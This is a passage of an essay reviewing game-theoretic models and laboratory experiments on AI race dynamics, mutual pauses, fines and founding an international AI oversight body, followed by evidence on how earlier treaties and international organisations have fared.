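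These models all assume that a disaster hurts everyone. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead puts the risk on the reckless developer alone. Safe developers pay an extra cost and progress more slowly than unsafe ones, which may suffer a setback. If that were accurate, states would have much less need of an international body, since each would bear the consequences of its own carelessness.

People may race even when doing so puts them at risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a growing private risk, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, and willingness to take risks did not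 explain them by itself. Most of the models below assume players who rely more on calculation than these participants did.

### When pausing is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
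- The cost of losing control, C, counts a safe win as 1. A C of 5 means that a catastrophe would be as bad as five safe wins would be good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how loosely capability is tied to victory.

A state that pauses has a safety level s of 1, and one that races has a safety level of 0.85, meaning that a racer's victory carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. The paper acknowledges that such surveys are a shaky basis for a number.

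Let P be a state's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy. For the leader, P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), and the laggard has the remaining chance. Racing against a paused rival improves a state's odds by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s)/σ. A state does better to pause, if its rival pauses, when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

It does better to pause even if its rival races when

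C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, P is 0.5, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and B is 1.5. The first threshold is then 1.59 and the second is 8.86. A state that races against a paused rival wins 82% of the time. The expected payoffs at three levels of C are:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Racing alone | Pausing alone | Both race |
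|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. When C is 5, they are in an assurance game, in which each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. When C is 10, each does slightly better by pausing, whatever the other does.

In the fourth outcome, called subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. This requires one state to have a clear lead. If the lead is large enough to give the leader an 88% chance of winning when both states choose the same policy, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once C passes 1.35, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.56. Subversion occurs between those values. A laggard is unlikely to win a careful contest, so it may need more persuading to stop than an equal would.

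These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, taking risks gives a state less of an edge, and the thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the first threshold rises to 2.93, even though racers in the model then gain less speed. A government that trusted its engineers might therefore race at a value of C where a more worried government would pause.

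"Moratorium" is also an odd name for the model's safe option, because two states that "pause" still finish the contest and one of them wins. The 0.50 in the table is an even chance of winning safely, so the formulas describe two states that proceed with great care. A ban that left nobody with superintelligence would have a different payoff, which would depend on how much each state valued its present position.

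The paper argues that governments increasingly perceive a high cost of losing control. It cites open letters, opinion polls, the founding of national AI safety institutes, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from frontier AI. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government would put C above 1.59.

### Bringing in the leader

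Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when two rival powers would keep to an agreement already in force. (The guarantees in the title are devices built into AI chips that could prove or restrict what the chips do.) They give the agreement a value of 1 to each side. Winning an AI race is worth U, an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and a state that defects first wins with probability w. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither side gains by defecting when

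U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

In their example, U is 1.5 and d is 10%, so the agreement holds as long as w is below 74%. Fast detection helps by keeping w close to 50%. Once d exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is one third here, even certain victory wouldn't justify defecting. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/U, but that doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

The same inequality covers the decision to join, where w is now a state's chance of winning if there is no agreement. According to the paper, a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join. But with the values in the paper's example, it would narrowly refuse, since racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08. If it thought the risk of catastrophe was 20%, racing would be worth only 0.96 and it would join. Such a leader stands to gain a good deal by winning, but it also has the most to lose if the race ends badly for everyone.

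Concessions from the laggard could make up the difference. In the first case, the leader needs an agreement worth a little more than 1.08. The laggard has a 20% chance of winning and expects only 0.27 from a race, so it could make large concessions and still prefer the agreement. Fearon's warning about bargaining applies here, because a wide range of acceptable agreements also gives the two sides a lot to argue over.

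The two developers may also disagree about who is winning. Suppose the leader thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and the laggard thinks its own chance is 60%. The leader would demand 1.22 and the laggard 0.81, for a total of 2.03. If the agreement is worth only 2 in total and concessions just move value from one side to the other, no division satisfies both. Outside information about capabilities made matters worse in the example based on Armstrong's model, but it might help here by correcting one side's optimism.

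Aarne and Petrie also compare two ways of policing an agreement. Under verification alone, each side can see a violation and respond, but both still own large amounts of unrestricted computing power, which they could immediately use for a very fast race if the agreement collapsed. Chips that enforced the rules themselves would prevent most violations, but a state that found a way around the chips' restrictions might gain a large lead while its rivals remained bound. An agreement enforced by chips could therefore be less stable, even though cheating would be harder.

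The assumption that defeat is as bad as catastrophe makes cooperation look easier than it may be. The paper acknowledges that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing to a rival is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the highest tolerable value of w falls from 74% to 68%. The paper also notes that a defector with a very large lead could give up some of that lead to work more carefully, which would reduce the risk that was supposed to deter it from defecting.

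### Fines that deter cheats can deter members too

In the models discussed so far, the only punishment for defecting is a return to racing. An oversight body might instead fine violators or revoke their licences, though it is easier to imagine this happening to a company than to a great power.

Consider a developer for which membership brings benefits worth $50 billion, perhaps through access to markets and chips. Obeying the rules costs it $20 billion. Cheating in secret would save that $20 billion and bring in another $25 billion. Inspectors catch half of all cheats, but they also wrongly penalise 5% of honest members. With a fine of F billion dollars, the developer expects:

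- 30 − 0.05F from joining and obeying
- 75 − 0.5F from joining and cheating
- 0 from staying out

Obeying is better than cheating when the fine is more than $100 billion, and better than staying out when the fine is less than $600 billion. In general, the fine must be more than the gain from cheating divided by the difference between a cheater's and an honest member's probability of being punished, and less than the net benefit of honest membership divided by the honest member's probability of being punished.

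If membership were worth only $24 billion, no fine would work. A fine would still have to exceed $100 billion to deter cheating, but any fine above $80 billion would keep honest developers out. If inspectors then improved and caught 80% of cheats, a fine above $60 billion would be enough to deter cheating, so the body could set one between $60 billion and $80 billion. Better detection deters cheating without making honest membership less attractive. Reducing wrongful penalties also deters cheating, and it makes honest membership more attractive.

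A new body probably can't set fines as high as a mature one could. Membership may be worth little until many developers have joined, so a high fine might deter the first developers from joining. Developers may also benefit from staying out. If outsiders gain $10 billion from the members' restraint, the highest workable fine in the first example drops from $600 billion to $400 billion.

Better detection also has a drawback if it requires more intrusive inspection. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to threaten a state's security. It is therefore better to make inspections more accurate without making them reveal more.

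### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the popular argument for racing, which it reconstructs as the claim that if we don't build advanced AI, they will, and that would be worse. This argument shows only that a state should race if its rival will, which is true in both games. To show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, one must also show that a state would do better to race even if it were sure its rival had stopped.

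Katzke and Futerman think it would not. They assume, without claiming to know, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, because the argument for racing requires it. They then argue that gradual improvement would let rivals keep up, so the advantage would have to come from a sudden leap in capability. Such a leap would also make racing more dangerous, because developers would be most likely to lose control during it and rivals who saw it coming would have a strong reason to attack first.

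This seems right, but it doesn't settle how the prize compares with the danger. If a lone racer is certain to win, the inequality from Aarne and Petrie reduces to U × (1 − d) < 1. A state that trusts its rival will hold back if this inequality holds, but otherwise it will race even if its rival has stopped. With a 15% risk of catastrophe, the threshold for U is about 1.18. A state that considers world dominance 10% better than its present position would therefore hold back, while one that considers it 50% better would race.

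Katzke and Futerman claim that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both states prefer that neither build superintelligence. By this calculation, such a chance is enough only for states that see little value in dominance. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, racing alone is worth a fifth as much as mutual restraint. If winning were worth 1.5 times as much as restraint, the chance of disaster would have to be 87% to bring the expected value of racing alone down to a fifth. Katzke and Futerman say that a mild preference for restraint would be enough for their conclusion. They also assume that states mainly want to survive and so place little value on dominance, which might not be true of an ambitious government.

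Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, first model the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks. They also lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would dominate the rest. Its lead might be too small, or rivals might steal the model or sabotage the project.

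They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but their revised payoffs only just support this. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are both worth 3, but if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0. A state with these payoffs never does worse by racing, so even slight doubt that its rival will hold back would make racing the better choice. They set aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

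Their better argument is that a country can influence its rival's choice. Racing may convince the rival that it must race too, while holding back leaves room for negotiation. Writing in 2025, they didn't think an AGI race had started, based on evidence that can go out of date quickly: governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies were releasing many advanced models openly.

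In other work, too, the answer depends on beliefs about cost and risk. According to Roussel and colleagues, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND Corporation report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compares strategies while allowing for the returns states earn along the way and their beliefs about costs and timelines. If each advance is profitable, a pause costs money even if AGI never arrives. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems to his model could create conditions for cooperation.

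Some of the authors have a stake in the conclusion. Two of the seven people who wrote the moratorium paper, Roussel and colleagues, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence. Leonard Dung co-wrote that paper, *Against racing to AGI* and the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so their agreement does not count as three independent findings. A UK research agency commissioned Aarne and Petrie to explore the hardware that their report recommends. Some opponents of restrictions also have a stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed some regulations on the ground that they would hurt the United States in a race with China. Anyone can check the algebra in these papers, but the conclusions depend on the choice of payoffs, which is a matter of judgement.

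Two states are in an assurance game if both expect a substantial risk of catastrophe and mainly want security. If either thinks the risk is small or the prize enormous, it will race even against a rival it trusts. Evidence that changed its estimate of the risk might stop it, but inspections wouldn't.

### More than two players, and divided governments

Nearly all of these models have two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by arguing that very few countries have the necessary computing power and talent. They expect that additional players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome, and add that several of the AGI programmes counted in 2020 belonged to actors who dismissed safety concerns.

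In the assurance game described at the start, a state with one rival did better to hold back if it thought the rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. If there are five rivals who decide independently, and one racer is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, the state must think each rival is at least 87% likely to hold back. With ten rivals, the figure is 93%. The modest trust that could sustain an agreement between two states might therefore be too little for an agreement among many.

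The models also treat each state as one person with fixed preferences. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government faces a presidential election every four years and may favour policies that bring benefits before then. A party's short-term interest could outweigh the country's long-term interest in a treaty. The other side would then have to estimate the chance that the current government will keep the agreement and the chance that the next one will.

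### How companies' payoffs differ

A company can lose no more than its owners have at stake, but a government may also count its citizens' lives. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and each firm chooses how fast to develop AI. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms ignore all other harm, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms considered any of it.

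In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). The firms race when the risk is below that level, because the extra growth outweighs the risk. If the rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up growth of (1 − g)α, so a race can persist until the risk exceeds this higher level.

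With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the two levels are 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. Between them, racing and restraint are both stable, so the firms face much the same problem of trust as two states in an assurance game. Faster safety research lowers both levels because the firms gain less by outpacing it. If g rises to 0.75, the levels fall to 0.25 and 0.5.

Companies also differ from states in how much they gain by coming first. The second-best AI company may still have plenty of customers, while a state that loses a military race may lose its independence. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two evenly matched players in a winner-takes-all race will each pause in return for the other's pause only if C is at least 1.59. If coming second is worth 70% as much as winning, the threshold drops below zero, and each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. A company has less to fear from a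 catastrophe than a state does, but it may also have less to fear from losing. Which difference matters more depends on how close the market is to winner-takes-all.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These remarks fit an assurance game, though an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to make them.

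Companies can develop a model in secret long before they release it, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain restraint only if they learn of a rival's internal progress soon enough. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a lead that it keeps after its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

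Faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is irreversible and each firm suspects that its rival may be of a type that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and a modest improvement in detection can rule out an immediate stop. This is because each firm would rather stop second, and learning of its rival's decision sooner makes waiting less risky. Once detection is fast enough, stopping immediately becomes stable again. An oversight body could avoid some of this waiting by having all its members stop on the same date.

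## Laboratory experiments on founding a common authority

In the four-player game described earlier, self-interest should lead three players to create an authority that makes its members contribute, while the fourth stays outside and profits from it. Kosfeld and colleagues paid 164 people at the University of Amsterdam to play either this game or a version with no authority. Most groups learned to create an authority, but they rarely tolerated an outsider.

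### Four players and one holdout

Players stayed in the same group of four for 20 rounds. As in the model, those who volunteered to join an authority learned how many of them there were, then voted on whether to form it, and the vote had to be unanimous. If it formed, the computer took all 20 points from each member, while everyone else chose how much to give. The members shared the 2-point cost of running the authority.

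Eleven groups played a low-return game, in which each point contributed gave every player 0.4 points. Another eleven played a high-return game, in which each point contributed gave every player 0.65 points. An authority needs at least three members to be worth having in the low-return game and at least two in the high-return game. Theory predicts authorities of exactly those sizes.

In the low-return game, only one or two of the 11 groups had an authority in the first rounds, but eight had one in rounds 18 and 19. In the high-return game, the number rose from four to eleven. About three quarters of the authorities included all four players. The outcome of the vote depended heavily on how many people had volunteered:

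| Volunteers | Votes that succeeded, low-return game | Votes that succeeded, high-return game |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 91% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 1 | 0% | 28% |

In the low-return game, two volunteers had good reason to refuse an authority, because it would have left each with less than the 20 points they started with. Three volunteers would have gained even if nobody else contributed, with each ending up with 23.3 points in the low-return game and 38.3 in the high-return game. They still turned the authority down 77% and 63% of the time, respectively.

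The prediction of partial membership fails because of this vote. It depends on three players accepting any authority that leaves them better off than having none, so that the fourth can safely stay out and collect 44 points. In the experiment, when a player stayed out, usually no authority was formed. Suppose a player in the low-return game has three willing partners, and nobody contributes if the vote fails. At the success rates in the table, joining is worth about 28 points on average and staying out about 25.5. Volunteers seem to have expected this, since on average they put the chance that all three others would volunteer at more than 60%.

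Kosfeld and colleagues describe four groups that had full membership for several rounds before one player dropped out. Each time, the other three voted down the smaller authority and cut their contributions. In three of the groups the dropout returned in the next round, and in the fourth the game ended before another round could be played.

The volunteers may have refused to get the holdout to join, or because they resented working for someone who did nothing. Kosfeld and colleagues consider both motives possible, and the experiment doesn't separate them well. A government worried about relative gains might vote the same way.

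Being able to create an authority raised average contributions in the low-return game from 5.0 to 10.6 points. Without that option, contributions started at 12.4 and had almost disappeared by the last round. In the high-return game, people contributed a good deal even without the option, and the increase from 12.4 to 14.1 could easily have been due to chance. Failed attempts may also do harm. When high-return groups failed to create an authority, their members contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option. That difference is just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07), but it is a reason to be careful about calling a founding conference that is likely to fail.

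### Groups of eight and twelve

Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, repeated the game with 308 students in groups of four, eight or twelve. Each player had 10 points a round, and each member of an authority gave up 1 point to fund it. Every contributed point produced 2.4 points, split evenly among the group. In groups of any size, an authority was worth having once half the group belonged to it, so players who cared only about money should have been just as successful at founding one in the larger groups.

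| | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an authority | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Attempts in which everyone volunteered | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Successful votes when everyone volunteered | 61% | 86% | 60% |
| Successful votes when at least three quarters, but not all, volunteered | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 points | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Detemple and Kosfeld write that authorities "almost never" formed in the larger groups. That slightly overstates how rare they were, since they formed in one round in seven or one in nine, but the drop from 39% is large. We can conclude very little from the 60% success rate for twelve willing players, because it comes from five attempts by two groups.

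The veto is part of the explanation. About a fifth of the players always voted against an authority that covered most of the group but not all of it. They almost always voted in favour when everyone had volunteered, so they did not object to authority as such. These players were about as common in large groups as in small ones, but a large group is more likely to contain at least one. About 42% of the four-player groups did, compared with 77% of the groups of eight and 90% of the groups of twelve. If each volunteer has a one-in-five chance of being such a player, the chance that none of the volunteers is one is 51% when three out of four volunteer, 21% when seven out of eight do, and 9% when eleven out of twelve do.

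Holdouts were also more stubborn in the larger groups. After a vote on a nearly complete authority failed, a holdout was 45% likely to volunteer in the next round in a group of four, but only 28% likely in the larger groups. Refusing to go ahead without the holdouts is therefore a weaker threat in a large group, where it often has to persuade several people at once. If two holdouts decide independently and each has a 28% chance of volunteering, both will volunteer only 8% of the time.

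Detemple and Kosfeld argue that majority voting is not a remedy for many groups because they lack an authority that could bind the people who lose the vote, and that lack is the problem the groups were trying to solve. They also cite an experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues in which letting groups of ten choose a lower minimum contribution worked no better than requiring full contributions.

In both experiments, a player who disliked partial membership could stop all the other volunteers from going ahead. A state that dislikes a treaty's membership can usually only decline to ratify, and the treaty still enters into force if enough others ratify it. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how much damage one ordinary state could do by objecting. They better represent the position of the United States or China, without which an AI agreement would achieve little.

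Larger groups do sometimes govern themselves outside the laboratory. Detemple and Kosfeld cite field research in which medium-sized groups, of roughly 60 to 80 households, were the most successful at organising collective action. This is hard to interpret, because a successful institution may attract members, making the group's size partly a result of its success. But it suggests that real communities have ways of dealing with holdouts that anonymous students lack.

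For AI, a small founding group that includes the powers essential to an agreement looks much more promising than a conference where dozens of states must all agree.

### Moving to a group that punishes

Attracting members may be easier for an existing authority than it was for its founders. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested something like this in 2006, with 84 people in groups of twelve. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between a regime with sanctions and one without. They then received 20 units and decided how much to put into their regime's fund. The experimenters multiplied each fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the regime's members.

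Everyone then received another 20 units. Players in the regime with sanctions could spend these on each other, and each unit spent either raised another player's earnings by one or lowered them by three. Before choosing a regime again, players could see the average contributions and earnings in both.

According to the abstract, quoted in Giberson (2006), players were initially averse to the regime with sanctions, but the "entire population" then migrated to it. In the final round, 93% of players were in that regime. On average, they contributed 19.3 of their 20 units and earned 51.4, while players in the other regime contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

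Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set beforehand for a successful replication. In Oxford only 64% of players ended up in the regime with sanctions, and in both Oxford and Warsaw members of that regime did not earn reliably more than other players. The general pattern is still much better established than most findings in this field.

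Each regime in the experiment had its own fund, so anyone who avoided the sanctions also lost the benefit of the others' contributions. Kosfeld and colleagues point out that designs of this kind remove the second-order free-rider problem from the start. The result therefore applies only to those benefits of an AI oversight body that members can withhold from outsiders, such as access to advanced chips, and not to a lower risk of catastrophe. The experimenters also provided the regime with sanctions, so the players didn't have to create it.

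Players were reluctant at first, but they accepted sanctions after seeing that people who did so earned more. A small oversight body with visible benefits might similarly persuade doubtful governments that a draft treaty could not, though it would need founders willing to join before those benefits were visible.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a shared catastrophe might make an authority unnecessary if every player could see that its own defection would trigger it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten and found that such fear can deter defection, but only if people know the threshold at which the catastrophe occurs.

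Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and said how many chips they intended to buy themselves, but they didn't have to keep their word.

If the other nine students each buy 15 chips, the tenth does better to spend €6 on the last 15 than to buy none and lose €15. This makes the game an assurance game, and nobody has to enforce the purchase.

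In other groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel set it only after everyone had bought their chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from this, plus the usual €0.05, but pays €1 for the chip. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. The students would all do best if they bought 200 chips between them, but each does better by leaving the expensive ones to the others, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

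With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. The other two failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than promised. With an unknown threshold, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain. The other four faced at least an 80% chance of catastrophe, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun.

Pledges were reliable only when students knew the threshold. Students who didn't know it pledged slightly more than those who did, about 16 chips each instead of 15, but then bought only about half as many, and at least three quarters of them broke their pledges. When the threshold was known, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had promised. Pledges were unenforceable in both cases, so students who knew the threshold kept theirs because breaking a promise would have hurt them too.

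In half of the groups the size of the loss was also uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20, but this made no significant difference. Even a €10 loss would have justified spending €6 to prevent it, so every student had a good reason to cooperate regardless of its size. The result is therefore weak evidence about how governments would act if they disagreed over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe at all.

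*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a later experiment in which cooperation succeeded when uncertainty about the threshold was small and failed when it was large. Behaviour changed sharply around the dividing line. With the payoffs from the 2012 experiment, that line would fall at an uncertainty range of about 16 chips, above which the last chip is worth less than €1 to its buyer.

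Nobody can specify with that precision how capable an AI system must be before its developers lose control of it. An oversight body could set an exact legal limit, such as an amount of computation, but this would not have the same effect as the known threshold in the experiment, because a developer that went slightly over the limit would probably cause no disaster and would know this. The body would need some other way to penalize developers that exceed the limit. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about climate change and recommend measures such as trade restrictions against countries that stay out of an agreement.

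### Racing with no authority to join

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in July 2026, reports the only experiment here that told its subjects they were developing a technology. It gave them no means of stopping the race. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a safe move took a company one step forward and an unsafe move took it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, or the two shared the prize if they tied.

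An unsafe move also earned 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earned 1 and 0.6, respectively. But a company that won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of its moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Over nine rounds, the average length, two companies that always play safe get 59 units each. Two that always play unsafe can expect about 7 units each if the maximum risk is 90%, 27 if it is 60%, and 61 if it is 10%. In the 10% version, the companies therefore had no shared interest in restraint, and an authority would have had nothing to fix. In the other two versions, they would have done much better by both playing safe, but each had a strong incentive to cheat. A company that plays unsafe in just one of the nine rounds wins the whole prize against a rival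 that always plays safe. Even with the 90% maximum, that one move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the company can expect about 99 units instead of 59.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported none of them. People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, perhaps because one unsafe move was such a good bet in both cases. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict how they played.

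In a search for other patterns, the researchers found that people were more likely to make an unsafe move after their rival had made one. For a player whose own last move had been safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). In the type of model the researchers had preregistered, the coefficient was only 0.282 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

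The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both companies had just played safe, being a step further ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe move (p = 0.048). That effect was no longer significant when the researchers left the player's first move out of the analysis. They caution that these associations do not establish that one move caused the next. A replication that preregistered these two patterns as hypotheses would be more useful than further analysis of the same data.

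If people do copy their rivals' unsafe moves, an oversight body would gain a lot by preventing the first unsafe move. The experiment doesn't show whether the players would have created such a body or obeyed it. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns to later versions.

### From paid volunteers to governments

The players had little to lose. Kosfeld and colleagues' subjects earned about €24 for two hours, and Detemple and Kosfeld's earned about €12 for an hour. In a group of four in the later experiment, voting down a three-member authority cost each volunteer 7 points (€4.20) if nobody then contributed. Since the experimenters paid out only one of the 20 rounds, the expected cost was 21 cents. Many people will pay that much to avoid working for a free rider. A government that expected an imperfect agreement to prevent a catastrophe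 would have a much stronger reason to accept it, and so might tolerate outsiders when a student in these experiments would not.

However, an outsider that kept racing could harm the members of an AI agreement, so governments have a stronger reason than the students had to insist on full membership. High stakes could therefore push in either direction, and experiments with larger prizes wouldn't show which, because a laboratory can't put national security at risk.

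Practice may matter more than money, since the most encouraging figures come from the end of the experiments, after the players had seen many failed attempts that cost them almost nothing. States may not get twenty attempts at founding an AI oversight body, and a failed one could delay them by years. But diplomats can talk before they vote, unlike the players in both founding experiments. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could exchange only proposals and pledges, and this was enough when the threshold was known.

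In the high-return game, the number of groups with an authority also dropped from eleven in round 19 to six in round 20, the final round, when there was no future cooperation left to protect. The low-return game had no significant drop. The high-return result is still some reason to doubt that developers would keep to an agreement when one of them thought it was about to win the race for good.

Founding the authority was the only difficult part of these games. Once it existed, the computer enforced its rules perfectly, so nobody could cheat and no inspector had to check. A real body might attract members and then fail to control them. The players were also equals, whereas an AI agreement would have to satisfy both the leading developer and those trying to catch up.

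Each student in these experiments voted alone, but a company's decision may need the support of its executives, board and investors, and a government may need its legislature to approve a treaty. The company or government may therefore include the kind of person who always votes against an agreement that leaves a rival out. Four governments could have more than four vetoes, so founding a body might be harder than the results for groups of four suggest. But a chief executive or president can sometimes overrule objectors, which no player could do.

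## How earlier treaties and international organisations have fared

Governments have been founding international organisations for two centuries, with far more at stake than the players in an experiment. The record is long enough for statistical analysis, but states choose which treaties to write and join, a problem that experimenters can avoid by deciding who plays which game.

### Which treaties change what states do

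For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched about 24,000 records for studies that had quantified a treaty's effects. They found 224, of which 82 gave enough detail for a combined analysis. Those 82 covered 53 treaties on trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security.

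Only the treaties on trade and finance made measurable progress towards their goals. In the other five fields, Hoffman and colleagues found no significant effect in the intended direction, and some results went in the opposite direction. For example, child labour rose in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child but fell in those that joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty of the postwar decades.

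*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, compares four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. It reports that, outside trade and finance, only enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without such provisions.

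This is likely because members of a trade agreement can withhold its benefits from a country that breaks its promises. That country may lose access to its partners' markets even if the agreement specifies no penalty.

The result on enforcement is an association, and negotiators don't include enforcement clauses at random. States may accept a clause mainly when they already intend to comply, which would make it look more effective than it is. Or they may insist on one when they expect cheating, which would make it look less effective. The poor result for oversight and transparency also doesn't show that an AI inspectorate would be useless. Under many human rights treaties, oversight means that a committee reads a government's report on itself, which is very different from sending an inspector with instruments.

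Treaties seemed to have larger effects when researchers measured from the date of signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating may change governments' behaviour. But a government may sign because it has already decided to change, in which case researchers would be crediting the treaty with something that would have happened anyway.

According to Poirier, smaller negotiating groups also did better, especially those with fewer than about five countries. This fits the experiments with groups of four, eight and twelve, though the countries in a small group may have agreed more to begin with.

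### Organisations that meet and achieve little

A treaty can create an organisation that then does almost nothing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as dead in any year when the *Yearbook of International Organizations* omitted it or listed it as inactive. She called an active organisation alive if its members traded with one another at least as much as their economies, distance, language and history would predict, and a zombie if they traded less. About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

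The Arab Maghreb Union went dormant four months after its founding because of an uprising in Algeria. Its officials kept meeting until 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn as president, and the members did not all meet again until 2012.

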